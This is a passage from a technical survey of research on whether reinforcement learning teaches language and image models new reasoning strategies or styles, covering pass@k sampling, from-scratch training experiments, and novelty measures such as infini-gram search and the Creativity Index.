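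The judge may have contributed to the AIME gap because it was instructed to treat missing steps as errors, which could penalise short but sound solutions. Wu and colleagues found that DAPO-32B's responses averaged 4,989 tokens across several mathematics benchmarks, compared with 1,426 for its base model. Having people grade solutions of similar length, without knowing which model wrote them, would help separate sound reasoning from thorough explanation.

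Yue and colleagues had also anticipated the problem, and read the correct solutions to the hardest AIME problems that Qwen2.5-7B could solve. They found at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge clearly. The sample is very small, but it shows that the base model was not always guessing.

Programming problems provide a partial check on whether the original model catches up by guessing mathematics answers. Wen and colleagues cite NVIDIA's AceReason models, whose developers reported gains with up to 1,024 attempts per problem, especially on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. When Wu and colleagues gave the 7-billion-weight version 2,048 attempts at each of 131 problems from that benchmark, it solved 83, and the model it was trained from solved 84. At least for that model, guessing at mathematics answers can't explain why the original caught up.

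### Training early checkpoints

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, argue that the order of training matters. They pre-trained a model with 1 billion weights on 50 billion tokens and saved copies (checkpoints) along the way. They trained some checkpoints directly with reinforcement learning and others first with supervised fine-tuning on written solutions to the same problems.

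After only 4 billion tokens of pre-training, direct reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%, and pass@32 also rose substantially. When reinforcement learning followed supervised fine-tuning, pass@1 rose but pass@32 fell slightly. Bansal and colleagues think the model had already learned from the written solutions used in fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning only refined what it knew. Without those solutions, it had to find its own ways to solve the problems.

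The tests stopped at $k=32$, so they can't distinguish new solutions from ones the base model rarely produces. If the base model solves a problem once in 200 attempts, its pass@32 is about 15%. Raising its success rate to one in ten would raise pass@32 to 97%, even if the solutions were the same. Yue and colleagues often had to go well beyond 32 attempts before the base models overtook the trained ones. They also trained their mathematics models directly from base models and still found that the range of problems the models could solve narrowed, so supervised fine-tuning can't be the only cause.

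The result was also less reliable than the average suggests. Some runs on early checkpoints failed to improve, and direct reinforcement learning helped less on harder competition problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mainly mathematical text to pre-training increased the gain on those problems much more than quadrupling the model's size did. Supervised fine-tuning beat reinforcement learning on pass@8 and pass@32 when it used about 23 different solutions per problem instead of one.

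### Predicting the result from the base model

If the effect of reinforcement learning depends so much on the starting model, it may be predictable. Bansal and colleagues found that checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher one afterwards.

Qu proposes measuring, before training, whether the model ever produces a complete solution and whether it can perform each necessary skill separately. If the model can do both, reinforcement learning should make its successes more common. If it has the skills but rarely combines them, it may need examples or staged rewards. If it lacks the skills, it needs to learn them first.

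In the experiments with three small models, the two skills were rotating a five-digit string and adding three to its first digit, dropping any carry. After learning only the separate skills, none of the models solved any of 150 combined problems in 64 attempts each, and reinforcement learning didn't help the two Qwen models. After Qwen3-1.7B had supervised training on 100 combined examples, reinforcement learning raised its pass@1 from 6.4% to 45.2% and its pass@64 from 18.0% to 48.2%.

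The third model, Gemma, was an exception. It had also solved none of the test problems before training, but reinforcement learning raised its pass@1 to 47.6%. Qu later found that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. If the test problems were equally hard, the original test had about a 64% chance of finding no successes. It was too small to find the rare successes that training could reinforce.

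Measuring the separate skills was less useful. Some models failed almost every test of the second skill on its own, but used it correctly within a longer solution. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show this measurement works better than looking for complete solutions.

The strategies a model already has can matter as much as its success rate. In *Select and Improve* (2026), some models learned to solve problems by reasoning forwards, some backwards, and some in either direction. Reinforcement learning taught the models that knew both directions to choose the one that suited each problem. The models that knew only one improved on harder problems for a while and then stopped, because they had no second strategy to choose. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) uses a controlled study to examine more directly where strategies come from.

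### New theorems in 2026

In a 2025 NeurIPS talk, Yue and colleagues asked whether language models had reached their "AlphaGo moment", meaning that they had discovered strategies their base models lacked. They answered that reinforcement learning in the open-source community might not have achieved this yet. A preliminary test of Magistral Medium, a reasoning model close to the best of its time, had given the same result as their tests of smaller models.

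By late 2026, language models had proved theorems that nobody had proved before, so they can't have copied the proofs from their pre-training data.

Models trained with reinforcement learning can produce individual proofs that are, in the strictest sense, absent from their pre-training data. But a new proof can combine familiar methods, just as a new Impressionist painting can use an old style, and the base model might have found such a proof with enough attempts.

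The results also don't show which stage of training produced them. Suppose a proof needs 50 correct steps, and an older base model gets each one right half the time, so its chance of completing the proof is about one in $10^{15}$. Better pre-training raises the success rate to 80% per step, which makes the chance about one in 70,000. Reinforcement learning then raises it to 95% per step, and the chance becomes about 8%. Neither stage alone accounts for the result, and neither has to introduce a new kind of step. Making ordinary steps more reliable can let a model find a complete proof that no realistic amount of sampling from the older model would have found.

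One direct test would be to give the base model the same problems, the same tools and a very large number of attempts, then check the results with a proof-checking program. If the base model is private, only its developers can do this. Even if the base model failed every attempt, its results would have to be compared with those of a version that had supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning.

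### Using the test for style

Most pass@k results are weak evidence about style because they count correct answers regardless of how the model reached them. Wu and colleagues found that ProRL's final answers became more alike after training, while its choices of individual tokens became less predictable. The model could have developed a new way of writing without solving any additional problems.

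The same sampling method can test for a style if "success" means showing the style instead of giving the right answer. To test for chartstitch, a researcher could generate $n$ pictures with the base model, count the $c$ that show the style, and use the same formula. Recognising those pictures is difficult. If a classifier wrongly accepts one ordinary picture in 1,000, a million pictures will produce about 1,000 false positives, which could hide a single real example. People could check the accepted pictures, but they would miss any real examples the classifier had rejected.

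Finding one example is also too low a standard, because a style has to recur. A stricter test would count an attempt as a success only if ten pictures of different subjects all had the same look. A model that draws chartstitch 1% of the time, independently for each picture, would succeed about once in $10^{20}$ attempts, while one that draws it 90% of the time would succeed in about 35% of them. Training could therefore let a model sustain a style even if single examples were already easy to find.

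A researcher should test the base model with both a short prompt and a full description, and report the results separately, because the model's chance of drawing chartstitch depends so much on the prompt. If the base model fails only with the short prompt, training has changed only what the model draws by default.

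## Experiments in which the pre-training data are known

Repeated sampling can show how often a base model does something, but not where it learned to do it. If Qwen writes a proof in an odd way once in 1,000 attempts, it may have copied the method from a web page or put it together from simpler parts. Outsiders can't check, because most companies keep their pre-training data private.

Some researchers train small models from scratch on data that they generated or chose themselves, so they can make sure that a pattern is absent from the data and not merely hard to find. They can also remove one kind of data, train the model again and see whether reinforcement learning still leads to the pattern, which would be far too expensive with a commercial model. The tasks are usually artificial, so the results may not apply to larger models.

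### A miniature language

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Azwar Abdulsalam, Nishil Patel and Andrew Saxe invented a language with 20 letters. Each letter has one to three rules, each of which replaces it with a string of two to six others. For example, one rule turns t into ka, and another turns k into csj. Using a rule forwards is an expansion, and using it backwards, such as turning csj into k, is a contraction.

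The pre-training data consisted of chains of random moves that weren't solutions to any problem. Each line of a chain applied one rule in one place, and the next line continued from the resulting word.

For reinforcement learning, a program chose a target letter and expanded it several times. The model received the resulting word and the target, and had to contract the word back to that letter within 256 tokens. The reward was 1 if the model's lines followed on from one another and ended at the target, and 0 otherwise. It didn't depend on whether each move obeyed the rules, so a chain with an illegal move could also score 1.

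Abdulsalam and colleagues checked the moves separately and sorted them into four classes. These examples use rules from their grammar:

| Class | What the move does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive | Applies one rule in one place | csja → ka |
| Macro contraction | Combines contractions that depend on one another | csja → t |
| Parallel contraction | Combines contractions in separate parts of the word | ciqgda → csja |
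| Spurious | Makes a change that the rules don't allow | csja → ta |

The pre-training data contained only primitive moves. The easiest problems had primitive solutions that fit within 256 tokens. Primitive solutions to the harder problems were longer, so the model could solve those problems only by combining steps.

### One compound move by hand

Suppose the word is jaocniqgda and the target is t. The relevant rules are c → jaocn, s → iq, j → gd, k → csj and t → ka.

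| Line | One rule at a time | With compound moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | jaocniqgda → ciqgda | jaocniqgda → ciqgda |
| 2 | ciqgda → csgda | ciqgda → csja |
| 3 | csgda → csja | csja → t |
| 4 | csja → ka | |
| 5 | ka → t | |

In the right-hand column, line 2 is a parallel contraction. It replaces iq with s and gd with j, and neither change depends on the other. Line 3 is a macro contraction, because ka doesn't exist until csj has become k. A model with room for only three lines would fail with the left-hand method but succeed with the right-hand one.

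### What reinforcement learning added

The pre-trained model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems from both groups within 16 attempts. This training first made single contractions more reliable. The model then began to produce valid macro and parallel contractions, and eventually reused a stable set of them.

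Training on only the hardest problems would probably have failed, because every attempt would have scored 0. But the training set also contained easier problems, on which the model could earn its first rewards. It could then use a compound move learned on an easier problem to shorten its solution to a harder one.

This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a pattern with no example in the pre-training data. But it doesn't show that the model learned to solve problems it couldn't have solved before, because with more than 256 tokens, the original model might have solved some of the hard problems one rule at a time. Reinforcement learning changed how the model wrote its solutions, so the result is more relevant to style than to mathematical ability.

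### Why imitating successes worked less well

Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, in which the model generates solutions and learns to imitate the ones that earned a reward. Rejection fine-tuning improved the model early on, but the gains levelled off. The model tried many compound moves, but most were spurious.

The difference lies in the failed attempts, which rejection fine-tuning throws away. Suppose GRPO samples $G$ solutions to a problem and $n$ succeed. A certain kind of move appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. Leaving out clipping and the KL penalty, the push towards that move is proportional to

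$$\sqrt{n(G-n)}\left(\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}\right).$$

The experiment used groups of four solutions. If two solutions succeed, and an illegal shortcut appears in one success and both failures, the three solutions containing the shortcut have a total advantage of $2\times(0.5-1)=-1$, so GRPO makes the shortcut less likely. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model only on the two successes, one of which contains the shortcut, so the model learns to use it.

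With unlimited samples and very small updates, both methods would push the model in the same direction. The gap arises because real training repeatedly updates the model on small groups of samples, where a useless move can easily appear beside a useful one.

### Changing the pre-training data

The experiment also shows what the model needed to learn before reinforcement learning. When generating the pre-training chains, Abdulsalam and colleagues multiplied the weight of every available contraction by a factor $\rho$. If a word allowed three expansions and one contraction, all otherwise equally weighted, the chance of a contraction was 1/4 at $\rho=1$ and 4/7 at $\rho=4$, the value in the main experiment.

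Models with a low $\rho$ never reliably developed compound moves during reinforcement learning. With a higher $\rho$, the moves appeared earlier and more often. Raising $\rho$ made contractions both more common and more likely to follow one another. To separate these effects, the researchers created another dataset with about as many contractions as at $\rho=2$, but fewer in succession. The model trained on this dataset behaved much like the one at $\rho=1$.

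The model therefore needed runs of contractions in its pre-training data. A macro contraction is such a run with the middle lines left out, so the data contained the sequences that the compound moves abbreviate, though not the moves themselves. In Boden's terms, this is closer to combination than to transformation.

### The same test on a larger model

Every compound move in the miniature language is a fixed string, so the model could have memorised the ones that earned rewards. Abdulsalam and colleagues tested this by asking Qwen3-4B, a model about a hundred times larger, to simplify logical circuits. They replaced the names of the logic gates with meaningless tokens, then used supervised fine-tuning to teach Qwen what each token did and how to remove one gate at a time. They then trained it using reinforcement learning, with a reward for the final answer and a limit of 128 tokens.

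The test set had 40 circuits at each of five difficulty levels. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen solved 39 of the 40 easiest circuits and hardly any of the others, even with 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, with 16 attempts, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits at the four harder levels. Each of those solutions used at least one valid shortcut that removed several gates at once.

In the next table, ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The symbol ⊕ means that exactly one of two inputs is true, so Y ⊕ Y is always false.

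| Shortcut | Needed during reinforcement learning | Correct uses where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

The variables were different each time, so Qwen had learned operations rather than particular strings. It also extended these operations to a third shortcut with a similar structure. It never used the fourth shortcut, although that is a standard rule in logic textbooks, which suggests that Qwen wasn't simply recalling rules from pre-training.

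However, Qwen's pre-training data are unknown, and the baseline is a version that had just learned to remove one gate at a time. The original Qwen may have been more likely to skip steps. This part of the study supports the claim that the shortcuts generalise, but the miniature language is better evidence that they were absent from the pre-training data.

### When reinforcement learning picks an old format

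Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, also trained models from scratch but reached almost the opposite conclusion. Their data combined mathematical documents with up to three collections of solved problems. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 give solutions as computer code, each with a different layout, while OpenMathInstruct2 gives them in ordinary sentences. The formats are easy to tell apart, so the researchers could count how often a model used each one.

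The researchers then rewarded only correct answers to the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K. A model with 150 million weights, pre-trained on all three collections, soon wrote almost everything in TinyGSM's format. The biggest rise in accuracy came at the same time, but pass@64 fell slightly by the end of training.

The format that a model settled on was usually the most accurate one at the start, but not always. One model began with 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, but switched to TinyGSM. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the pre-training data, the starting shares were similar and TinyGSM was still more accurate, yet the model settled on OpenMathInstruct1 and ended up less accurate. A model with a billion weights shifted to ordinary sentences, its rarest format at the start. Knowing the pre-training data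 is therefore not enough to predict which style will take over.

Training also made the chosen style more uniform. A model pre-trained only on TinyGSM began using one kind of quotation mark in its code instead of two. A stronger KL penalty (a coefficient of 0.01 instead of 0.001) preserved some solutions written in sentences, with little loss of accuracy.

The two studies are compatible because their rewards put different pressure on the models. In *Echo Chamber*, the familiar formats could all earn rewards, so training only had to choose among them. In the miniature language, solutions to the harder problems did not fit in the available space when written the familiar way. The researchers also looked for different things. Counting formats would not reveal a new kind of shortcut inside a TinyGSM program, because the program would still count as TinyGSM.

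### How a rare kind of solution takes over

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) examines a simpler case, in which the data contain the right method but not often enough. The task is to multiply a list of numbers, each 1 or −1. A long solution gives the running product after each number, so for 1, −1, −1 it reads 1, −1, 1. A short solution gives only the final answer.

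Models quickly learned to write correct long solutions, but they couldn't learn to answer in a single step when the list was long. Their short answers were guesses and were right half the time. If a share $p$ of the training examples had long solutions, the model wrote long solutions with probability $p$, so its accuracy was $(1+p)/2$.

The result was different when the model always chose the most likely next token. A long solution starts with the first running product, and half of the short answers start with the same symbol. After writing that symbol, the model continues only if the share $p$ of long solutions in the training data satisfies $p>(1-p)/2$, which means $p>1/3$. Below that threshold, it stops and is no better than chance. The same threshold appeared in the experiments.

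Reinforcement learning changes the balance because long solutions succeed more often. If the model learns only from its correct outputs, the new share of long solutions is

$$p'=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)/2}=\frac{2p}{1+p},$$

so the odds of a long solution double in each round. Starting from 25%, one round is enough to reach 40% and pass the threshold. Starting from 0.1%, it takes nine. In the experiments with 50 numbers and 25% long examples, accuracy rose from chance to 100% after very little reinforcement learning.

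Before training, the model already used this method in a quarter of its random samples, but not in its most likely output. The method would therefore seem new to anyone who compared only the most likely outputs before and after training. This is tail reweighting in Li and Liu's sense, though 25% is a large share for a tail.

### Combining known functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that reinforcement learning can teach a new skill by combining old ones. They made up names for 25 functions that change a string of letters. If one function removes repeated neighbouring letters and another reverses a string, applying them in turn to "tiheass" gives "tiheas" and then "saehit".

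The researchers first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each function separately. Then they hid the definitions and trained it on problems that applied two functions in turn, rewarding correct answers. They tested it on functions that had not appeared in the second stage.

Reinforcement learning on two-function problems raised accuracy to about 30% on problems with three functions and about 15% on problems with four. Reinforcement learning on single functions left both accuracies near zero. With rejection fine-tuning on the same two-function problems, accuracy on three-function problems never exceeded 2.6%.

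Their pass@k results help explain why Yue and colleagues found so little. On one- and two-function problems, the starting model caught up with the trained model when both were given more attempts. On five-function problems, the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. This growing lead would not have shown up on a test made up mostly of easy problems.

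Llama's pre-training data are unknown, but they almost certainly contained a lot of code in which one function is applied to the result of another. Before reinforcement learning, more than half of Llama's errors on three-function problems came from ignoring the combination altogether. The first stage of training, which used only single functions, may have caused these errors. In that case, reinforcement learning would partly have restored an ability that Llama already had. Yuan and colleagues could test this by giving the original Llama the functions' definitions and asking it to combine them.

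### Following the probability of a chess move

Most of these studies look at complete solutions, but Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured how training changed the probabilities of individual chess moves. They pre-trained models on human games from the website Lichess, then fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the models on chess puzzles, giving a reward only if every move was correct.

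On easy puzzles, training mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already among the model's three most probable. On hard puzzles, it more often brought a correct move into the top three from a probability below 5%, which Shen and colleagues call tail discovery, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that was already in the top three. This mixture helps explain why the chance of solving a puzzle in one attempt rose steadily, while the chance of solving it in 16 attempts barely changed for the larger models.

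A move with a 5% probability has a 56% chance of appearing at least once in 16 samples, so it is not very rare. But a solution that needs three such moves has a probability of only one in 8,000. Gains on single moves therefore compound, as they do over the steps of a long proof.

The results also show that reinforcement learning does more than strengthen a model's existing preferences. If it did only that, the old and new probabilities would be related by $\pi_{\text{new}}\propto\pi_{\text{old}}^{\alpha}$, with a single exponent $\alpha$ for all positions. This formula fitted only moderately well, and the best exponent varied considerably between positions.

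### Why the conclusions differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how difficult the problems were for the starting model. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) varied this difficulty in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They pre-trained small models on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right. Reinforcement learning never improved pass@128 on problems in that range. When they applied reinforcement learning to problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could occasionally solve, pass@128 rose on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20.

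The researchers also varied how often a particular setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, appeared in the pre-training data. When simple problems in that setting made up 0.1% or less of the data, reinforcement learning failed to extend the model's skills to it. When they made up 1%, reinforcement learning succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations. A small amount of relevant pre-training data can therefore determine whether reinforcement learning appears to create an ability.

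The need for a first success also explains some conflicting results about combining skills. In *Select and Improve*, models that had learned each skill separately gained nothing from reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts, while models that had also seen two-part examples improved a lot. Yuan and colleagues gave no such examples in their second stage, but they started with two-function problems, which Llama could already solve given enough attempts. *OMEGA* used reinforcement learning only on separate skills, so the training never rewarded the model for combining them.

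In *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch and concluded that GRPO only sharpens tendencies from pre-training. They used 1,000 samples for reinforcement learning, while Zhang, Neubig and Yue used 200,000. So their result is good evidence about short runs, but little evidence about patterns that take many rounds of training to develop.

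These differences don't remove every conflict. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) found that a few supervised examples taught models to combine steps in short programs, if the examples allowed no shortcuts. Reinforcement learning maintained this ability but did not extend it to longer combinations. By contrast, *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that reinforcement learning on an arithmetic puzzle produced solutions with structures absent from training. The tasks are so different that neither result refutes the other.

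### Image models that have hardly seen art

Ren and colleagues' photograph-only model is the closest visual equivalent of these experiments. They took care to keep art out of the whole system, including the text encoder that processes prompts. It was trained only on text, so its training data might have included the word "Cubism" but no Cubist paintings.

Ren and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a few paintings by each artist, then estimated which training images had most influenced its output. The top five were all paintings for a picture in Picasso's style, but photographs for pictures in the styles of Matisse and Lichtenstein. Ordinary photographs may therefore supply some ingredients of a painting style, such as vivid colours and rounded shapes, although the model still learned each style by imitation.

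Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which an image generator pre-trained on photographs is then trained with reinforcement learning and given no paintings to copy. The painting networks of Mellor and colleagues and of Abrahamsen and Yao come closest, but neither experiment started with a pre-trained image generator. Without the term that kept a painting close to its photograph, Abrahamsen and Yao's network swapped light and dark about half the time, because the second network could still reconstruct the original. This suggests that the missing experiment might also produce looks that the training objective allows but does not require.

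The choice of reward would matter a great deal, because an aesthetic predictor has learned from people's ratings of art and could bring painting styles back in through its scores. File size contains no information about art, so rewarding Ren and colleagues' model for small files would show whether the smooth, plain look that Black and colleagues obtained depends on pre-training on clip art. Researchers would need to sample the model extensively before this reinforcement learning, because some artwork remained in its pre-training data.

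## Testing whether a pattern is new

Researchers who generate their own training data know what it contains. If a model was pre-trained on billions of web pages or pictures, they have to search that data for earlier examples of a pattern, and the result depends on what they count as a match. For example, a sentence can combine words for the first time and still follow a very common grammatical pattern. Researchers also have to run the same test on the base model's output, because a model can produce something new before any reward training.

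### New pictures before any reward

A diffusion model that learned its training task perfectly would only make copies, as Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explain. At each step, the ideal model pulls a noisy picture $\phi$ towards the training pictures $\phi_i$:

$$s_t(\phi)=\frac{1}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\sum_i W_i(\phi)\,\big(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\phi_i-\phi\big).$$

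Here $\bar\alpha_t$ rises from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a finished picture, and $W_i(\phi)$ is the probability that $\phi$ is a noisy version of training picture $i$. If $\phi$ moves slightly closer to one training picture, that picture's $W_i$ grows and it pulls $\phi$ more strongly, until $\phi$ becomes an exact copy of it.

Convolutional networks, a common design for image models, can't learn this ideal. They compute each pixel from a limited window around it and treat similar windows alike anywhere in the picture. In effect, they match each window to a training picture separately, so the output is a mosaic of small patches that can come from different pictures.

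In Kamb and Ganguli's simplest example, the training data are one black picture and one white one, and the window is three pixels square. Every pixel in the output must then match the majority colour of the block around it. Stripes two pixels thick satisfy this rule, because six of the nine pixels in each block match the one in the middle. The model can therefore draw stripes without any reward, even though neither training picture contains an edge.

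The theory predicted the output of small trained networks from their starting noise. The median $r^2$, where 1 is a perfect match, was at least 0.90 on each of four datasets for the network it predicted better. The theory also reproduced trousers with three legs. Late in the process, each window is less than about five pixels wide, so no part of the network can register how many legs there are. The fit was weaker (0.77) for a network with attention layers, which connect distant parts of a picture and are common in current generators.

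Researchers disagree about where this novelty comes from. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* attributes the small windows to statistical properties of the pictures rather than to the network's design. Levine and Weiss (2026) argue in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* that neither explanation is enough. They trained slightly different networks on the same 1,000 celebrity faces and gave them the same starting noise. The standard network, which has three pooling layers (layers that shrink the picture inside the network), made new and fairly realistic faces. Adding a fourth pooling layer led mostly to copies of the training faces, removing one of the three led to distorted faces, and using fewer channels led to blurred faces.

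The blur is a consistent look that comes from the network's size, so a fair baseline must be the same network before reward training, given the same prompts. If 12% of the base model's pictures have no close match in the data, and 15% have none after reward training, the reward can account for at most the extra three percentage points.

### Searching for exact phrases

The simplest test for text is whether parts of it occur word for word in the training data. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) checked generated text for new word sequences and new sentence structures in *How much do language models copy from their training data?* Later tools, such as the search engine infini-gram, made it practical to search trillions of words. Infini-gram stores a list of every position in the data, sorted by the text that starts there. For the text "red ink red sea", the list is "ink red sea", "red ink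 red sea", "red sea", "sea". The two entries that start with "red" are next to each other, so the engine can find and count them by repeatedly halving the list. A list of 4.6 trillion entries takes about 42 halvings.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses infini-gram to search all the training data of OLMo, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. For one version, the data contains 3.2 billion documents, including those used for fine-tuning. OLMoTrace takes one response from the model and highlights passages that also appear in the training data. To choose them, it finds the longest match starting at each token and discards any match that lies inside another. It then keeps the passages made of the rarest tokens, up to one for every 20 tokens in the response, and retrieves up to ten documents containing each. The search takes about 4.5 seconds on average.

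When OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, OLMoTrace matched "I'm going on an adventure" to fan fiction about hobbits. In a correct solution to a competition problem, one line of the calculation appeared word for word in the fine-tuning data. Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the output. A passage that isn't highlighted may not be new either, because OLMoTrace leaves out most of the common matches.

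Small changes to a passage can also hide its source from an exact search. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that many programs share. For passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method on a measure of how highly each ranked the true source. It did better than the rival on passages of seven tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable. Exact search can therefore find copies well, but its failure to find a match is weak evidence that a passage is new.

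### The Creativity Index

The Creativity Index, from 2024, measures how much of a text someone could rebuild from phrases on the web. Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, first calculate the share of words that are not part of any matching phrase of at least $L$ words. They call this share $\text{uniq}(x,L)$ and add it up over a range of lengths:

$$\text{CI}(x)=\sum_{L=L_{\min}}^{L_{\max}}\text{uniq}(x,L).$$

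Suppose the first six words of a ten-word sentence occur together on the web, and the sentence has no other matches of five or more words. The share of words outside any matching phrase is 0.4 when the minimum phrase length is five or six words, and 1 when it is seven or eight. The index adds the shares for these four lengths, giving 0.4 + 0.4 + 1 + 1 = 2.8. One version of the test also counts close paraphrases as matches.

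Lu and colleagues searched 900 million web documents. Professional writers and famous speakers scored 66.2% higher than language models on average. The gap was 31% for poems, 52% for novels and 115% for speeches. Many of the human texts were online, so the researchers had to remove documents that copied or quoted them. This may have raised the human scores by also removing other writing that borrowed the same phrases.

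The comparison of models before and after training on human preferences is more relevant to reinforcement learning. The index fell by 30.1% when only exact matches counted and by 8.9% when paraphrases counted too. Lu and colleagues suggest that the models had settled on wording that people liked. The finished models had also undergone supervised fine-tuning, which may account for part of the decline. Still, the result counts against the idea that preference training generally leads to new phrases. o3's odd vocabulary suggests that rewards for correct answers can have the opposite effect.

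The index can also miss a new style. If a model started every paragraph with a common apology and ended it with a common proverb, the pattern might be new, but the index would be low because each phrase is familiar.

### Why an unseen phrase may not be creative

Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) object in *Death of the Novel(ty)* that a phrase can be new simply because it makes no sense. They asked 26 professional writers to rate expressions in short passages of fiction, some from the *New Yorker* and some written by language models. An expression counted as creative if it was original, made sense by itself and fitted its context.

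To measure how unfamiliar each expression was, they estimated the probability of every word from the training data of the OLMo models:

$$P_\infty(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})=\frac{\text{count}(c\,w_i)}{\text{count}(c)},$$

where $c$ is the longest run of words just before $w_i$ that occurs in the data. If "in a whisper that" occurs 400 times and "embarrassed" follows it once, the probability is 1/400. They then combined the probabilities into a perplexity, with a higher value for a less familiar expression.

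Raters classed expressions in the most unfamiliar quarter as creative about 9% of the time. One that they did not class as creative was GPT-5's description of a prayer said "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". About a quarter of the creative expressions were more familiar than average, including a human writer's "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers".

The 91% is weaker evidence against the measure than it looks, because the writers called expressions original in only 7% of all ratings. The odds that an expression was creative roughly doubled with each standard deviation of unfamiliarity, so the measure is somewhat informative. The objection also concerns quality, and a bad style can still be new. Still, it is a good reason not to treat a rise in unseen phrases as evidence of a style, since nonsense would produce the same rise without any recurring pattern.

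### Grammatical templates

Comparing grammar can find patterns that a search for exact wording misses. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) replaced each word with its part of speech and looked for sequences that recurred across many texts. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share only the word "a", but both follow the template article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun.

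One study compared the templates (repeated sequences of parts of speech) that an OLMo model used most often with a sample of 10 billion tokens from its pre-training data. About 75% of the templates were among the sample's 50,000 most common sequences of six parts of speech, compared with 34% of randomly chosen sequences that were not templates. OLMo also learned the templates early. By the first saved checkpoint, after 4 billion tokens, it was already much better at predicting text that fit them than other text.

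The other 25% are not necessarily new. Thirty-six parts of speech allow about 2.2 billion sequences of six, so a template could be common in English without being in the top 50,000. The software that labels the words also makes mistakes. Most of the errors therefore probably make templates look newer than they are.

Finding a template in the pre-training data doesn't explain how often the model uses it. At least one six-word template appeared in 97% of the OLMo model's summaries of film reviews, compared with 46% of summaries written by people. Shaib and colleagues' results support their conclusion that fine-tuning did not create most of the templates, but testing whether it made them more frequent would require counting them in the base model's output too.

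### Neighbours in a space of styles

Pictures have no words to search for, so researchers turn each one into a list of numbers and look for the nearest training picture. If $f$ is the network that produces the numbers, the distance from a generated picture $y$ to its nearest neighbour is

$$d(y)=\min_i\big[1-\cos\big(f(y),f(x_i)\big)\big],$$

where the minimum is over all training pictures $x_i$. As with rewards for novelty, a large distance is evidence that the picture is new only in the features that $f$ measures.

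*The Shape of Art History in the Eyes of the Machine* (2018) trained neural networks to recognise labelled styles without giving them any dates. The features they learned still arranged the paintings in a smooth chronological order, and the two main dimensions corresponded to distinctions drawn by the art historian Heinrich Wölfflin, such as linear versus painterly. This is good evidence that the features capture real stylistic differences, but the networks learned them to separate known styles, and a new style might differ in some other way.

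The distance also needs a reference point. One way to get one is to remove some real paintings from the data and measure how far they are from their nearest neighbours among those that remain. If ordinary held-out Impressionist paintings are typically 0.3 away, the same distance for a generated image is little evidence of a new style.

The artwork most similar to a generated picture may not be its source. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, built image generators from many separately trained parts so that they could remove everything a generator had learned from one artist. In one case, the closest match to a generated landscape among 50,000 artworks was by the eighteenth-century painter Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's work hardly changed the landscape. When a generator had learned from only 1,336 artworks, removing the artist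 with the closest match changed the picture considerably.

Dai and Gifford measure how much a generated picture depends on its training data with the "counterfactual radius", the largest change in the picture that results from removing any one artist, person or image. Across 24 generators trained on between 256 and 162,770 images, the average radius shrank as the number of training images grew. But a radius of zero doesn't make a picture new. Of 3,731 black-and-white handwritten digits, 14 stayed exactly the same whichever training image they removed, presumably because many other images contained the same information.

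Branwen argues in *Style-Aware Generative Models* that a model may be able to paint something very like the *Mona Lisa* if its training data includes parodies of the painting but not the painting itself. To test whether a style depends on earlier examples, researchers would have to remove all works in that style and their imitations.

### Probability under the base model

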